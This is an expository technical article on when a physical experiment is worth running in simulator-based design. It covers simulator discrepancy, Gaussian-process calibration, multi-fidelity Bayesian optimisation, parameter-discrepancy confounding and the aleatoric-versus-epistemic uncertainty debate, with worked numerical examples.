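# Reward uncertainty in simulator-based design: when a real experiment is worth running

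## The choice between simulating and testing

Simulator-based design scores candidate products, controllers, molecules or operating policies in a computer model before anyone builds or deploys them. The model is cheaper to use than a real experiment, but it is wrong to some degree, so a candidate with an excellent score may perform poorly in reality. Reward uncertainty is the designer's uncertainty about the gap between the score and real performance. A real experiment usually reduces this uncertainty, but it can take time and money or wear down equipment, so it is hard to know when one is worth running.

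Robotics is a typical case. A robot's controller depends on a handful of tuning parameters, which engineers often set by hand in experiments that take time and wear out the robot. A simulator usually exists already from the robot's design, and researchers had long used such simulators to give learning on the real robot a head start. *Virtual vs. Real* (Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that they had no principled way to weigh the effort and accuracy of a simulation against those of an experiment.

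### Two designs and a simulator

Suppose an engineer has two designs, A and B. Her simulator scores A at 10 and B at 9, where higher is better. She must build one of them. She can do so now, run more simulations first, or pay for a physical test first.

A design, written x, is any candidate that the optimiser can choose. Here there are two, though in practice x often ranges over a continuum of settings. The simulator's score is a proxy reward, s(x): a quantity she can compute cheaply in place of the true objective, f(x), which is what she wants to be high in the real world. The discrepancy δ(x) is the systematic difference between them:

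f(x) = s(x) + δ(x)

If δ(A) is −3 and δ(B) is −1, the true values are 7 and 8, and an engineer who trusts the scores builds the wrong design. If δ is −3 for both, the true values are 7 and 6, and she builds the right one even though both scores are 3 too high. B is the better design only when δ(B) exceeds δ(A) by more than 1, so the choice depends on how the simulator's error differs between the two designs. The overall size of the error may not matter at all.

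The discrepancy is the mismatch with reality that remains after calibration, which means fitting a simulator's unknown parameters to real observations. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, noted that modellers typically fitted these parameters ad hoc and then made predictions as if nothing else were uncertain. Their method accounts for the remaining uncertainty about the parameters and also tries to correct for the mismatch that persists even at the best-fitting values. Calibration can correct a wrong friction coefficient, but a simulator with no friction term may not match reality at any parameter setting. Statisticians call this misspecification, and it makes a discrepancy unavoidable.

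A physical test is one real experiment on one design. It returns a reading y = f(x) + ε, where ε is measurement noise, and it takes more time and effort than a simulation. Marco and colleagues worked with a motorised cart that balances a pendulum, and they counted one second of waiting for each simulation and thirty for each experiment. In chemistry and drug discovery, repeated experiments take years of effort (Frazier, 2018, *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*).

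### What more data can settle

The engineer has two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation between repeats, which remains however well anyone knows the system. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and suitable data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Someone about to flip a coin has aleatoric uncertainty about whether it will land heads or tails, because studying the coin will not help. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but this uncertainty is epistemic because they can look the word up.

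If the engineer tests design A five times, the readings will scatter. Averaging them tells her more about f(A), but a sixth reading will be just as noisy. Her ignorance of δ(A), by contrast, is epistemic, and the tests reduce it. Running the simulator on A again usually tells her nothing new, since a deterministic program returns 10 every time. Simulating other designs can still be useful because it may find a design C with a score of 12.

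*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) classifies an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a refined model, and as aleatory if not, so the border between the two kinds depends on what the modeller can do. For example, some of the scatter in the tests of A might come from the temperature of the workshop. Once the engineer records the temperature, that part of the scatter becomes predictable and changes category. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that the two kinds often coexist and interact in engineering applications.

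The meaning of "epistemic uncertainty" also varies between fields. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares the vocabulary of physicists and machine-learning researchers, the latter usually use it to mean the uncertainty in a model's parameters after training, which more training data would reduce. This narrow sense leaves out the discrepancy, δ(x). An engineer could train a statistical model on a million simulator runs, bring its parameter uncertainty close to zero, and still know nothing about δ(x). Hüllermeier and Waegeman's wider definition is more useful here because it also includes doubt about whether the right kind of model is in use.

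Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that the distinction matters for decisions because people can often postpone a choice or act to reduce their uncertainty first. They are replying to a common Bayesian argument that the distinction need not matter, since someone forced to choose now can average over everything unknown, whatever its source. An engineer who can pay for a test can reduce her uncertainty before choosing, so she needs to know how much of it the test would remove.

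### Predicting a design nobody has tested

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions that gives each design a predicted value and a variance. The modeller supplies two ingredients. The mean function m(x) is the prediction before any data, and the kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the values at two designs, usually higher the more alike the designs are. After n tests at designs x₁, …, xₙ, the prediction at any design x is a normal distribution with mean and variance

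μₙ(x) = m(x) + kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + η²I)⁻¹ (yₙ − mₙ)

σₙ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + η²I)⁻¹ kₙ(x)

Here yₙ is the list of the n readings and mₙ is the list of prior means at the tested designs, so yₙ − mₙ is the list of surprises. The vector kₙ(x) holds the covariances between x and each tested design (the ᵀ turns it into a row), and the matrix Kₙ holds the covariances among the tested designs. The noise variance of a reading is η², and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first formula moves the prior mean by a weighted sum of the surprises, with more weight on tests of designs similar to x. The second subtracts the variance explained by the tests from the prior variance. These are textbook results, and *GRAPE* (2026), a paper on problems with many design parameters, starts from the same posterior.

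With a single test, the matrices reduce to ordinary numbers. Suppose the engineer takes the simulator's scores for A and B, 10 and 9, as her prior means. For illustration, she gives each design a variance of 4, sets the covariance between them at 2, and sets the noise variance at 1. She tests A and reads 8, a surprise of −2. The mean for A falls to 10 + (4/5)(−2) = 8.4, and its variance drops from 4 to 0.8. The mean for B also falls, to 9 + (2/5)(−2) = 8.2, because a simulator that overestimates A probably overestimates B, but B's variance drops only to 3.2. A still has the higher mean, though a reading below 7.5 would have put B ahead.

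The variance formula does not depend on the readings. For a fixed kernel and noise level, the engineer can therefore calculate exactly how much variance a test will remove before running it, though not which way it will move the means. The formula also separates epistemic uncertainty from measurement noise. The variance σₙ²(x) is the epistemic uncertainty about f(x), whereas a new reading at x would have variance σₙ²(x) + η², where η² is the noise variance. After ten tests of A, σₙ²(A) is about 0.1, while η² is still 1.

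All of this depends on the kernel, and a variance computed from a poor kernel looks as precise as one computed from a good kernel. Practitioners commonly choose the kernel's parameters by maximising the likelihood of the data, but two or three physical tests provide little data for this. Marco and colleagues chose theirs from some initial experiments and then held them fixed.

### The loop of Bayesian optimisation

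Bayesian optimisation uses these predictions to choose each next evaluation. It dates back to work by Kushner, Žilinskas and Močkus in the 1960s and 1970s. It suits problems with up to about twenty design parameters where the designer can run at most a few hundred evaluations.

In the standard loop, as Frazier describes it, the user places a Gaussian process prior on f and evaluates a first batch of designs spread across the range. The algorithm computes the posterior from all the data so far, then evaluates the design that maximises an acquisition function, a formula for how useful it would be to evaluate a given design next. It adds the result to the data and repeats these steps until the budget runs out. The user then chooses either the best design evaluated or the design with the highest posterior mean.

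The most common acquisition function is expected improvement, EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f*, 0)], where f* is the best value observed so far and E is the average over the posterior. It is large where the predicted mean or the variance is high, so the search covers both promising designs and unexplored ones.

With a simulator, each turn of the loop involves choosing whether to simulate or test, as well as which design to evaluate. This is multi-fidelity optimisation, and expected improvement works badly for it because a simulation can never raise the best value observed in reality. Its expected improvement is therefore zero, and the loop would run only physical tests. Frazier prefers to value an observation by how it changes the predictions at every design. By this measure, a cheap, biased simulation has some value, as long as the statistical model links the simulator's output to the true objective.

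### Why a large variance does not justify a test

It is tempting to send the most uncertain design to the laboratory. The two-design example shows what is wrong with that. Keep the variances at 4 but raise the covariance between A and B to 4 as well, which amounts to assuming that the simulator is off by the same unknown amount for both. A test of A now moves the two means together, and A stays exactly one point ahead whatever the reading. The engineer's uncertainty about A was large and the test removed most of it, yet the money was wasted, since no result could have led her to build B. (If she were also free to build nothing, and would do so below some threshold, the same test could be worth a good deal.)

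An experiment that could change the choice must still be worth the time and money it takes. If A and B differ by a tenth of a point, finding out which is better may be worth a month of testing for a part that goes into a million cars, but hardly an afternoon for a single prototype. Marco and colleagues choose each evaluation, simulated or physical, by how much they expect it to reduce uncertainty about where the best design lies. That measure alone would always favor the physical experiment, which reveals the true objective directly, so they divide the expected reduction by the effort each type of evaluation takes. They also remark that uncertainty about the simulation is "by itself irrelevant", because only performance on the physical system counts.

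Their measure still rewards information about which design is best, which can be hard to get and almost useless when two designs are nearly equal. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, instead value data by its effect on the system's performance. This fits the engineer's problem more closely, and it is the idea behind the value of information, the expected improvement in the final decision from seeing a result before deciding.

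Even a free test can do harm if the statistical model is wrong. Parikh and colleagues cite the classical result that free evidence has nonnegative expected value for a coherent Bayesian, and add that this fails when beliefs are misspecified. Suppose the simulator's error is the same for designs A and B, but the engineer treats the two errors as independent. She tests A, gets a result of 8, and lowers her estimate of A to 8.4 but leaves her estimate of B at 9. She therefore builds B, which is in fact one point worse than A, whereas without the test she would have built A.

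### Three kinds of evidence

Theoretical results identify, under stated assumptions, the conditions in which testing can be worthwhile. Parikh and colleagues, for example, prove that when a system has not changed since calibration, no strategy for collecting data improves on the policy that is optimal in the simulator. They describe a retailer who computes each store's orders from a demand model fitted to past sales. If demand has since risen and a store sells out, the retailer cannot tell from the sales record whether a larger order would also have sold, and can find out only by placing one. Determining how often real simulators meet such conditions requires empirical evidence.

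In controlled benchmarks, researchers specify both the "true" objective and faster approximations that serve as proxies for it. In one of Frazier's examples, which concerns aircraft wing design, a slow, accurate simulator represents reality, and two faster simulators are each reliable in different regions of the design space. Because researchers can evaluate the true objective, they can compute regret, which is how far the chosen design falls short of the best one. They can also repeat a run as often as they like while making the proxy better or worse. However, these benchmarks include only the proxy errors that researchers thought to introduce.

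Trials on physical equipment include real noise, real costs and errors that nobody designed. They are also small. Marco and colleagues, for example, tuned two parameters on one laboratory rig and ran each method ten times. On real hardware the best possible design is usually unknown, so a trial can show that one method beat another but not how far either fell short of it.

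## Separating simulator error from other uncertainty

Suppose the engineer tests design A, which her simulator scored at 10, and measures 7. Part of the gap may be measurement noise, part may come from a badly fitted parameter, and part may be discrepancy that no parameter setting would remove. She can repeat the test to reduce the noise, or recalibrate the simulator to correct the parameter. If the cause is discrepancy, she needs to know whether it also affects the simulator's score for design B.

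### Six sources of uncertainty

Kennedy and O'Hagan divide the uncertainty in a simulator's predictions into six sources. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the right values of the simulator's parameters θ. Model inadequacy is their name for the discrepancy. Residual variability is variation in the real process even when every condition represented in the simulator stays the same, though some of it might disappear if the modeller recognised more of the relevant conditions. Parametric variability arises when the simulator needs an input that nobody will control in use, such as the load a customer puts in a van. Observation error comes from measurement. Code uncertainty arises when the simulator is too slow to run at every design, so the engineer fills the gaps with an emulator, a statistical approximation fitted to the runs she has time for.

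Which kind of evidence reduces which source follows from these definitions:

| Source | More simulation | Repeated tests of one design | Tests of new designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter uncertainty | Not without real observations | A little | Yes, if the discrepancy does not mask the parameter |
| Model inadequacy, δ(x) | No | At that design and similar ones | Yes, across the tested range |
| Residual variability | No | No, but they show its size | No |
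| Parametric variability | No, but it can show the effect | No, but they show its size if the input varies between tests | No |
| Observation error | No | It averages out | Partly, where designs behave alike |
| Code uncertainty | Yes | Hardly | Hardly |

More simulation reduces only code uncertainty, which is already almost zero for an engineer whose simulator runs in a second. *A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification of Physical Model Parameters* (2021), which covers simulators of heat and fluid flow in nuclear systems, notes that code uncertainty is zero when analysts run the original model instead of an emulator. It also counts numerical approximation errors as part of model uncertainty, because analysts generally find the two hard to separate. Observation error can also be absent, as in *Inverse uncertainty quantification of a mechanical model of arterial tissue*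 (2022), where the calibration data are the output of another simulation.

Repeated tests are the most direct way to separate noise from everything else. Suppose the engineer tests A five times and reads 8.2, 6.1, 7.4, 5.8 and 7.5. The average is 7.0 and the sample variance is about 1, so the standard error of the average is about 0.45. The simulator's score of 10 is more than six standard errors away, which noise cannot plausibly explain. She could not have concluded this from a single reading unless she already knew how noisy her tests were.

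Real data sets sometimes have this structure. In its discussion of how to assess discrepancy, the documentation for the emulator software mogp-emulator describes a spot-welding experiment with ten repeats at each of twelve settings. With that many repeats, an analyst should be able to estimate the measurement error quite precisely while also estimating the discrepancy parameters.

However, repeated tests do not separate residual variability from observation error, since both make readings of the same design differ. They also do not reveal errors common to all the tests. Sung and Tuo, in *A review on computer model calibration*, describe setup errors, which occur at random during an experiment but can bias the estimates systematically. If the engineer mounts design A slightly crooked and then tests it five times without remounting it, the average of her readings contains the full effect of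 the mounting. She would have to take the rig apart and reassemble it between tests for this error to appear as scatter in the readings.

### What disagreement between simulators leaves out

Physical repeats cost money, so it is tempting to measure uncertainty by comparing several models instead. Machine-learning researchers do this with ensembles, groups of models trained for the same task, and treat disagreement between the members as epistemic uncertainty. The justification is the law of total variance. If Y is the outcome to predict and M is the model that happens to be right, then

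Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | M)] + Var(E[Y | M])

The first term is the average variance within each model and the second is the variance between the models' mean predictions.

Suppose the engineer has three calibrated simulators and considers each equally likely to be right. They predict 8, 10 and 12 for the same design, and each has a run-to-run variance of 1. The mean prediction is 10, so the variance between models is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67. Adding the within-model variance of 1 gives a total of 3.67. The within-model variance is usually interpreted as aleatoric and the between-model variance as epistemic.

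Suppose that all three simulators leave out the same friction loss, which lowers real performance by 3. The correct predictions would have been 5, 7 and 9. Their mean is 7 instead of 10, but the variance within models is still 1 and the variance between them is still 2.67. An error that shifts every prediction by the same amount changes neither variance. If the engineer suspected such a loss and gave its size a variance of 9, her total variance would rise to 12.67, but she could not have estimated that 9 from the three predictions. Simulators often share errors because their builders work from the same textbooks and leave out the same effects that are hard to model.

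An unnoticed simulator error can also be counted as the wrong kind of uncertainty. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) show in *Position* that a method that does not account for bias overestimates aleatoric uncertainty and underestimates epistemic uncertainty. For example, suppose a simulator is 2 too high at half the tested designs and 2 too low at the other half, and the true noise variance is 1. An analyst who assumes the simulator is right and estimates the noise variance from the differences between its predictions and the test results will get 4 + 1 = 5. She will then treat a correctable error as scatter that no test could reduce, and she may stop testing when tests would have helped most.

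Jiménez and colleagues add that current methods capture only part of the epistemic uncertainty that comes from variance, and that different methods capture different parts. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) reports a theorem that even properly rewarded training on ordinary predictions destroys an ensemble's epistemic signal. Close agreement among an ensemble's members is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

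### A term for the discrepancy

Kennedy and O'Hagan deal with the missing error by giving it a term of its own. In the notation used so far, their model of a physical reading is

y = ρ s(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

where the simulator's output s now depends on the parameters θ as well as the design, and ρ is an unknown scale factor. The scale factor handles errors of proportion. If real performance is 80 per cent of the simulated value at every design, then ρ = 0.8 accounts for the whole error and δ(x) is zero. With ρ fixed at 1, the same error becomes a discrepancy of −0.2 s(x, θ), which is larger for designs with higher scores. According to Sung and Tuo, most later research fixes ρ at 1.

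Nobody knows the function δ(x), so the model gives it a Gaussian process prior. A common choice of kernel is

k(x, x′) = τ exp(−Σⱼ γⱼ (xⱼ − xⱼ′)²)

where the sum runs over the design parameters. The variance τ expresses how large the simulator's errors are likely to be. Each γⱼ controls how quickly the error changes as design parameter j changes. If the γⱼ are large, a test of one design reveals little about the error at another. If they are close to zero, the error is nearly the same everywhere and hardly affects the ranking.

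If θ is known, the prediction for an untested design is the simulator's score plus an estimate of the discrepancy δ(x) from the tests of other designs. The engineer did this earlier for A and B, using her variances and covariance as a prior on the discrepancy. If θ is unknown, the usual method is to draw many values from its posterior and average the predictions. If the simulator is also slow, Kennedy and O'Hagan model s with a second Gaussian process and fit everything together. Some later researchers prefer to fit this emulator to the simulation runs alone and then hold it fixed, because two flexible functions fitted to the same data can be hard to tell apart.

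Estimates of δ(x) are easy to overinterpret. δ(x) is defined as reality minus the simulator, so it has a value at every design once ρ and θ are fixed. Yet mogp-emulator's *Discussion* of why a model needs a discrepancy term describes the term as a tool for representing a very complicated difference simply, and says it has no "true" value. The advice makes more sense as a reminder that the simulator's error did not physically come from a Gaussian process.

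### Two ways to connect the simulator to reality

Kennedy and O'Hagan also assume that δ is independent of the simulator's output. Marco and colleagues keep this assumption in their method for tuning robots. They model real performance as simulated performance plus an independent error, and they put both kinds of evaluation into a single Gaussian process. Each evaluation has a label t, equal to 0 for a simulation and 1 for a physical test, and the kernel is

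k((x, t), (x′, t′)) = k_sim(x, x′) + t t′ k_err(x, x′)

The product t t′ equals 1 only if both evaluations are physical tests. The covariance between two physical tests therefore includes both k_sim and k_err, while the covariance between a simulation and any other evaluation includes only k_sim. The relative sizes of k_sim and k_err reflect how good the simulator is.

Poloczek, Wang and Frazier (2016), in *Multi-Information Source Optimization*, start from the true objective instead. They treat each cheap source ℓ as the truth plus its own bias, f(x) + b_ℓ(x), where each bias has an independent Gaussian process prior. The covariance between source ℓ at x and source m at x′ is

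Σ₀(x, x′) + 1[ℓ = m] Σ_ℓ(x, x′)

where Σ₀ is the kernel of the true objective, Σ_ℓ is the kernel of the bias of source ℓ, and 1[ℓ = m] equals 1 if the two sources are the same and 0 otherwise. The true objective counts as source 0 and has no bias. The prior mean of each bias is usually zero, since people seldom have a strong view about its direction.

These two models give different predictions, even though they can look like the same equation rearranged. Suppose the engineer expects a new design C to perform at about 6. In Marco and colleagues' model, the simulated score has a prior variance of 12 and the error has a variance of 4. If she runs the simulator and gets 10, she now expects C to perform at 10 in reality, with a variance of 4, because the score gives no information about the error.

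In Poloczek and colleagues' model, suppose the true objective has a variance of 12 and the simulator's bias has a variance of 4. The score then has a variance of 16, three quarters of which comes from the true objective. If the score is 4 above the engineer's prior mean of 6, she therefore raises her estimate by three quarters of the difference and predicts 6 + 0.75 × 4 = 9, with a variance of 3. A high score in this model is partly evidence of a favourable bias, which becomes important once an optimiser picks the highest scores. The choice of model depends on what the engineer believes about her simulator, and a few physical tests may not show which belief is right.

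Poloczek and colleagues stress the difference between bias and noise. Much earlier research on multi-fidelity optimisation assumed that low-fidelity sources were noisy but unbiased. If so, averaging enough low-fidelity evaluations would recover the true value, and a physical test would only reach the same answer faster.

### A floor that simulation cannot lower

In the models of Kennedy and O'Hagan and of Marco and colleagues, the discrepancy sets a limit on what simulation can achieve. With ρ and θ fixed, real performance is the sum of two independent parts, and simulation runs contain information about only one of them. After any set of runs,

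Var(f(x) | runs) = Var(s(x) | runs) + Var(δ(x))

Simulator runs can reduce the first term to zero but do not change the second, because the prior treats δ as independent of everything the simulator produces. For design C, the variance is 12 + 4 = 16 before any simulation. One run of a deterministic simulator reduces it to 4, and further runs do not reduce it any more. If θ is unknown, the remaining variance is usually higher, since runs alone do not determine the right parameters.

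A physical test of C does reduce the second term. She has already simulated C, so subtracting the simulator's score from the test reading gives a direct, noisy measurement of δ(C). With a noise variance of 1, the test would cut the variance from 4 to 0.8, as the test of A did. Testing a different design also helps if its discrepancy is related to δ(C).

In Poloczek and colleagues' model, the limit depends on the kernels of the truth and the bias. If the kernels have the same shape, simulating other designs does not lower the variance of 3 that remained after the run of C. If the engineer assumes that the bias varies more slowly than the true objective, simulations of other designs help her separate the two, and the variance falls further. That extra information comes from her assumption about smoothness, and she still has not observed the real system.

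Using more simulators can also help if their errors are independent. Suppose each of three simulators has an independent bias with a variance of 3, and the engineer knows nothing else about the design. The average of their scores has an error variance of 1, and with a hundred such simulators it would be 0.03. If all the simulators also share a bias with a variance of 3, these figures become 4 and 3.03. Poloczek and colleagues extend their model to groups of sources with correlated biases for this reason. Their examples include simulations of one physical process that use similar approximations, experiments run in the same location, and laboratory workers with comparable training, so physical tests may share errors too.

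All these floors depend on a variance that the engineer has to supply. Without physical tests, the engineer has no data on the size of δ, and a guess that is too small will make simulation look sufficient. A few early tests spread across the designs are useful even if they don't identify the best one, because they show how wrong the simulator tends to be.

### When a parameter absorbs the error

So far θ has been fixed. If the engineer estimates θ and the discrepancy δ from the same tests, the two become confounded. For any value of θ, however absurd, setting δ(x) = f(x) − s(x, θ) makes the model match reality perfectly. Even with unlimited data, the engineer could therefore learn only the sum s(x, θ) + δ(x), not its two parts.

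Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, study this problem in an example small enough to check by hand. A simple machine turns effort x into work. The simulator is s(x, β) = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency without losses, and its true value is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction:

f(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At x = 4, for example, the simulator with the true efficiency gives 2.60 and the real machine gives 2.17.

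O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, reports what happens when an analyst ignores the discrepancy and fits a straight line through the origin. The estimates of β are below, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Number of tests | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
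| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

More data make the analyst more certain of a wrong estimate. With 91 tests at efforts between 2 and 6, the true value is about 17 standard deviations from the estimate. Only one estimate, 0.656 from 31 tests at low effort, is close to the truth, and that is luck, because estimates over that range settle at 0.605 as tests are added. The estimate also changes with the range of the tests because friction takes a larger share of the work at higher effort. An engineer who fitted β on two ranges and got different estimates would have good reason to suspect the simulator.

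O'Hagan's second example is more directly relevant to design because it concerns the location of a maximum. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator has one parameter for the initial rate of heating and one for cooling, and no setting of them reproduces the real curve. The real temperature peaks at 12.17 at time 2.24. Fitted to 91 observations between times 0.1 and 1, the simulator predicts a peak of 19.42 at time 5.00. Even when the observations run from 0.4 to 4 and so include the peak, the estimated time is 2.52, with a standard deviation of only 0.04. Someone who used this simulator to decide when to remove the object at its hottest would remove it too late and be overconfident about the timing.

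Adding a discrepancy term with a zero-mean Gaussian process prior partly fixes this. For the simple machine, the posterior for β becomes much wider and no longer gets worse with more data, but it still misses the true value of 0.65. This happens because the prior favours small discrepancies, and a wrong value of β can produce smaller ones than the true value does. With β = 0.65, the discrepancy is −0.12 at x = 2 and −0.43 at x = 4, while with β = 0.57 it is only 0.04 and −0.11.

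Predictions are more reliable than parameter estimates. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan find that the model with a discrepancy term predicts the machine's output correctly within the range of the data, and O'Hagan shows that these predictions improve with more tests. The engineer chooses between designs by their performance, so she may not need to know β within the tested range. Sung and Tuo recall that Kennedy and O'Hagan warned against treating calibrated parameters as the true physical values.

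### What prior knowledge repairs

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recover the true efficiency only after they put realistic knowledge about the machine into the prior on the discrepancy δ. They require δ to be zero at x = 0, because the machine does no work without effort. The slope of δ must also be zero there, because losses are negligible at very low effort, and it must be negative at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, because losses grow as effort increases.

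The condition that δ has zero slope at the origin does the most to define β. The slope of real output there equals β plus the slope of δ, so under this condition β equals a slope that can be measured, and a change in δ cannot offset a change in β at that point. An engineer can often supply this kind of knowledge without any statistics. She may know, for example, that a simulator ignores friction and that friction can only reduce output.

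Another group of remedies changes the definition of the parameter. Overstall and McGree (2022), in *General Bayesian L² calibration of mathematical models*, explain why some statisticians want to do this. The value that Kennedy and O'Hagan's method estimates depends on the kernel chosen for δ, and this dependence does not diminish as the number of observations grows. Two analysts with unlimited data and different kernels could therefore disagree forever about θ. L² calibration instead defines the target as the value of θ that minimises

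∫ (f(x) − s(x, θ))² dx

which is the total squared error of the simulator over the range of designs. This value does not depend on any prior.

Sung and Tuo illustrate the difference with an artificial example in which the L² target is −0.179. From 31 noisy observations, L² calibration gives −0.184 and Kennedy and O'Hagan's method gives −0.082. The simulator's curve is visibly closer to the true one with the L² estimate, but Kennedy and O'Hagan's method can still predict well because its discrepancy term corrects the simulator's error. A Bayesian variant of L² calibration keeps the Gaussian process but makes the discrepancy δ orthogonal to the simulator's gradient in θ. Roughly, this stops δ from reproducing the effect of a small change in the parameters.

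These methods define θ precisely, but the value they define need not be physical. For the simple machine, least squares with unlimited, evenly spread tests converges to the L² target, so the bottom row of the table above gives the L² values. These are 0.605, 0.565 and 0.529, depending on the range, and none of them is the machine's efficiency. L² calibration suits an engineer who wants the best version of her simulator over a known range of designs. To use the efficiency for another machine, she needs to know something about the discrepancy.

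Extrapolation remains difficult with either approach. Far from the data, the mean of a zero-mean Gaussian process returns to zero and its variance returns to the prior value, so the prediction is the calibrated simulator's output with a wide interval. O'Hagan warns that the interval may still be too narrow. If the tests stop at x = 4 and the engineer wants a prediction at x = 20, where the real output is 6.5, the simulator with β = 0.565 predicts 11.3. With the true efficiency it predicts 13, twice the real value. The true efficiency gives a worse prediction because the wrong value of β had absorbed some of the friction.

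To extrapolate well, the engineer needs to know how δ behaves where nobody has tested, which O'Hagan calls seriously challenging. The conditions at 0, 0.5 and 1.5 provide little information about friction at 20. This matters in practice because an optimiser searching for better designs can easily leave the region where the engineer has tested the simulator. It is therefore worth checking how far a candidate is from the nearest tested design before trusting its corrected score.

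### Choosing tests that separate the two

The choice of tests can also reduce the confounding. Much of the research on test plans aims at accurate prediction. For example, Sung and Tuo describe plans that minimise the posterior variance averaged over the range of designs. An analyst can compare such plans before running any test. But a plan that gives accurate predictions may still leave θ and δ badly confounded, so some researchers have begun to design tests specifically to reduce the confounding.

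Arendt and colleagues, in a 2016 study that Sung and Tuo review, use a preposterior analysis. Before collecting any physical data, the analyst calculates how uncertain the calibration parameters are likely to remain after a proposed set of tests spread evenly over the range. If the expected uncertainty is large, the tests will not separate the parameters from the discrepancy, and the analyst can change the plan before spending the money.

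Krishna and colleagues (2022) instead split the budget between tests chosen by D-optimality and tests that fill the gaps between designs. D-optimality selects the tests expected to give the most precise parameter estimates if the simulator is right. The simple machine shows why the gap-filling tests are necessary. The information about β in a test at effort x is proportional to x², so a D-optimal plan for efforts up to 4 would put every test at x = 4. Friction is at its worst there, and the estimate would converge to 2.17/4 = 0.54. Repeating the test would never expose the error, because any single point fits some straight line through the origin. Tests at other efforts would reveal the curvature in the output, though O'Hagan notes that this takes a lot of data even in this example.

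Another option is to measure more than one output in each test. Sung and Tuo cite several studies in which measuring multiple outputs made the parameters substantially easier to identify. A wrong value of θ that fits one output may fit the others badly, and an extra sensor may cost much less than an extra test.

Sequential methods use earlier results to choose new tests. Some aim to predict the discrepancy δ better across the whole range, and others choose simulation runs to improve the emulator. A designer who only has to pick one candidate can leave δ poorly known at designs that have no chance of being the best, so the best tests for calibration may not be the best for her decision.

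### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated

The difficulty of separating parameters from discrepancy has a parallel in a wider dispute about epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Much of the recent argument comes from machine learning, where researchers commonly write total uncertainty as the sum of the two kinds. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) sets out the standard formula, which uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

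H[p(z)] − E[H[p(z | θ)]] = information gain about θ

Here z is a future outcome and the average is over the current beliefs about θ. The first term is the total uncertainty, the second is the supposed aleatoric part, and the difference is the supposed epistemic part. The paper argues that these labels have acquired several incompatible meanings. One sensible definition takes aleatoric uncertainty to be the entropy that would remain after infinite data, and epistemic uncertainty to be the entropy that such data would remove. The formula computes both from the current model alone, which may be wrong about both.

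*Position* (2025), a paper about uncertainty in language-model agents, goes further and concludes that nobody can separate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty exactly. Some of its evidence comes from ensembles of image classifiers. Aleatoric estimates were about as good as epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar images, which is supposed to be an epistemic task. The epistemic estimates also predicted noise in human labels as well as the aleatoric ones did. The paper also cites a claim that the two kinds of uncertainty are not additive even in the prediction interval of a linear model.

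The claim about linear models is true of intervals, but it is weaker than it sounds. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 and the fitted line a standard deviation of 4, the prediction has a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5, so the variances add but the interval widths do not. Noise still affects epistemic uncertainty, because a noisier test reduces it less. When the engineer tested A with a noise variance of 1, her epistemic variance fell from 4 to 0.8. With a noise variance of 4, it would have fallen only to 2.

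Other researchers still treat aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as distinct. *JUCAL* (2026) presents a method for classifiers that adjusts them jointly, as separate quantities. It describes the two in much the usual way, but notes that these descriptions are not precise mathematical definitions and that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty in practice.

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) takes a position between the two sides. It argues that the distinction is clear only within a chosen model of analysis, and that the same source of uncertainty may be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen reached much the same view in engineering sixteen years earlier. This view fits the engineer's case well, because the exact split between her variances depends on the kernel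 and noise level she assumed, and is wrong if either assumption is wrong.

The evidence from image classifiers applies only partly to physical testing. A classifier often learns from one label per image, so it has to infer the noise from a model of everything else. An engineer can repeat a test and estimate the noise from the scatter, whatever her simulator predicts. Repeats do not settle what counts as noise, as the crooked mounting showed, but they do prevent her from mistaking simulator error for scatter. The sceptics' case is much stronger where repeats are impossible or unfunded.

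*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* disputes a different part of the usual definition, that data can always reduce epistemic uncertainty. It cites earlier work that treats the source of an uncertainty and its reducibility as separate questions. It also cites a 2026 study of neural networks in which uncertainty about the parameters persists even after the data have fully determined the function. Likewise, with a flexible discrepancy term for the simple machine, unlimited tests of the same kind would reveal the whole output curve over the tested range but leave β unknown, even though uncertainty about β is epistemic by any ordinary standard. This does no harm while the engineer stays within that range, because her choice depends on the curve. The paper's own argument concerns uncertainty about predictions, which matters more to anyone who has to act on them.

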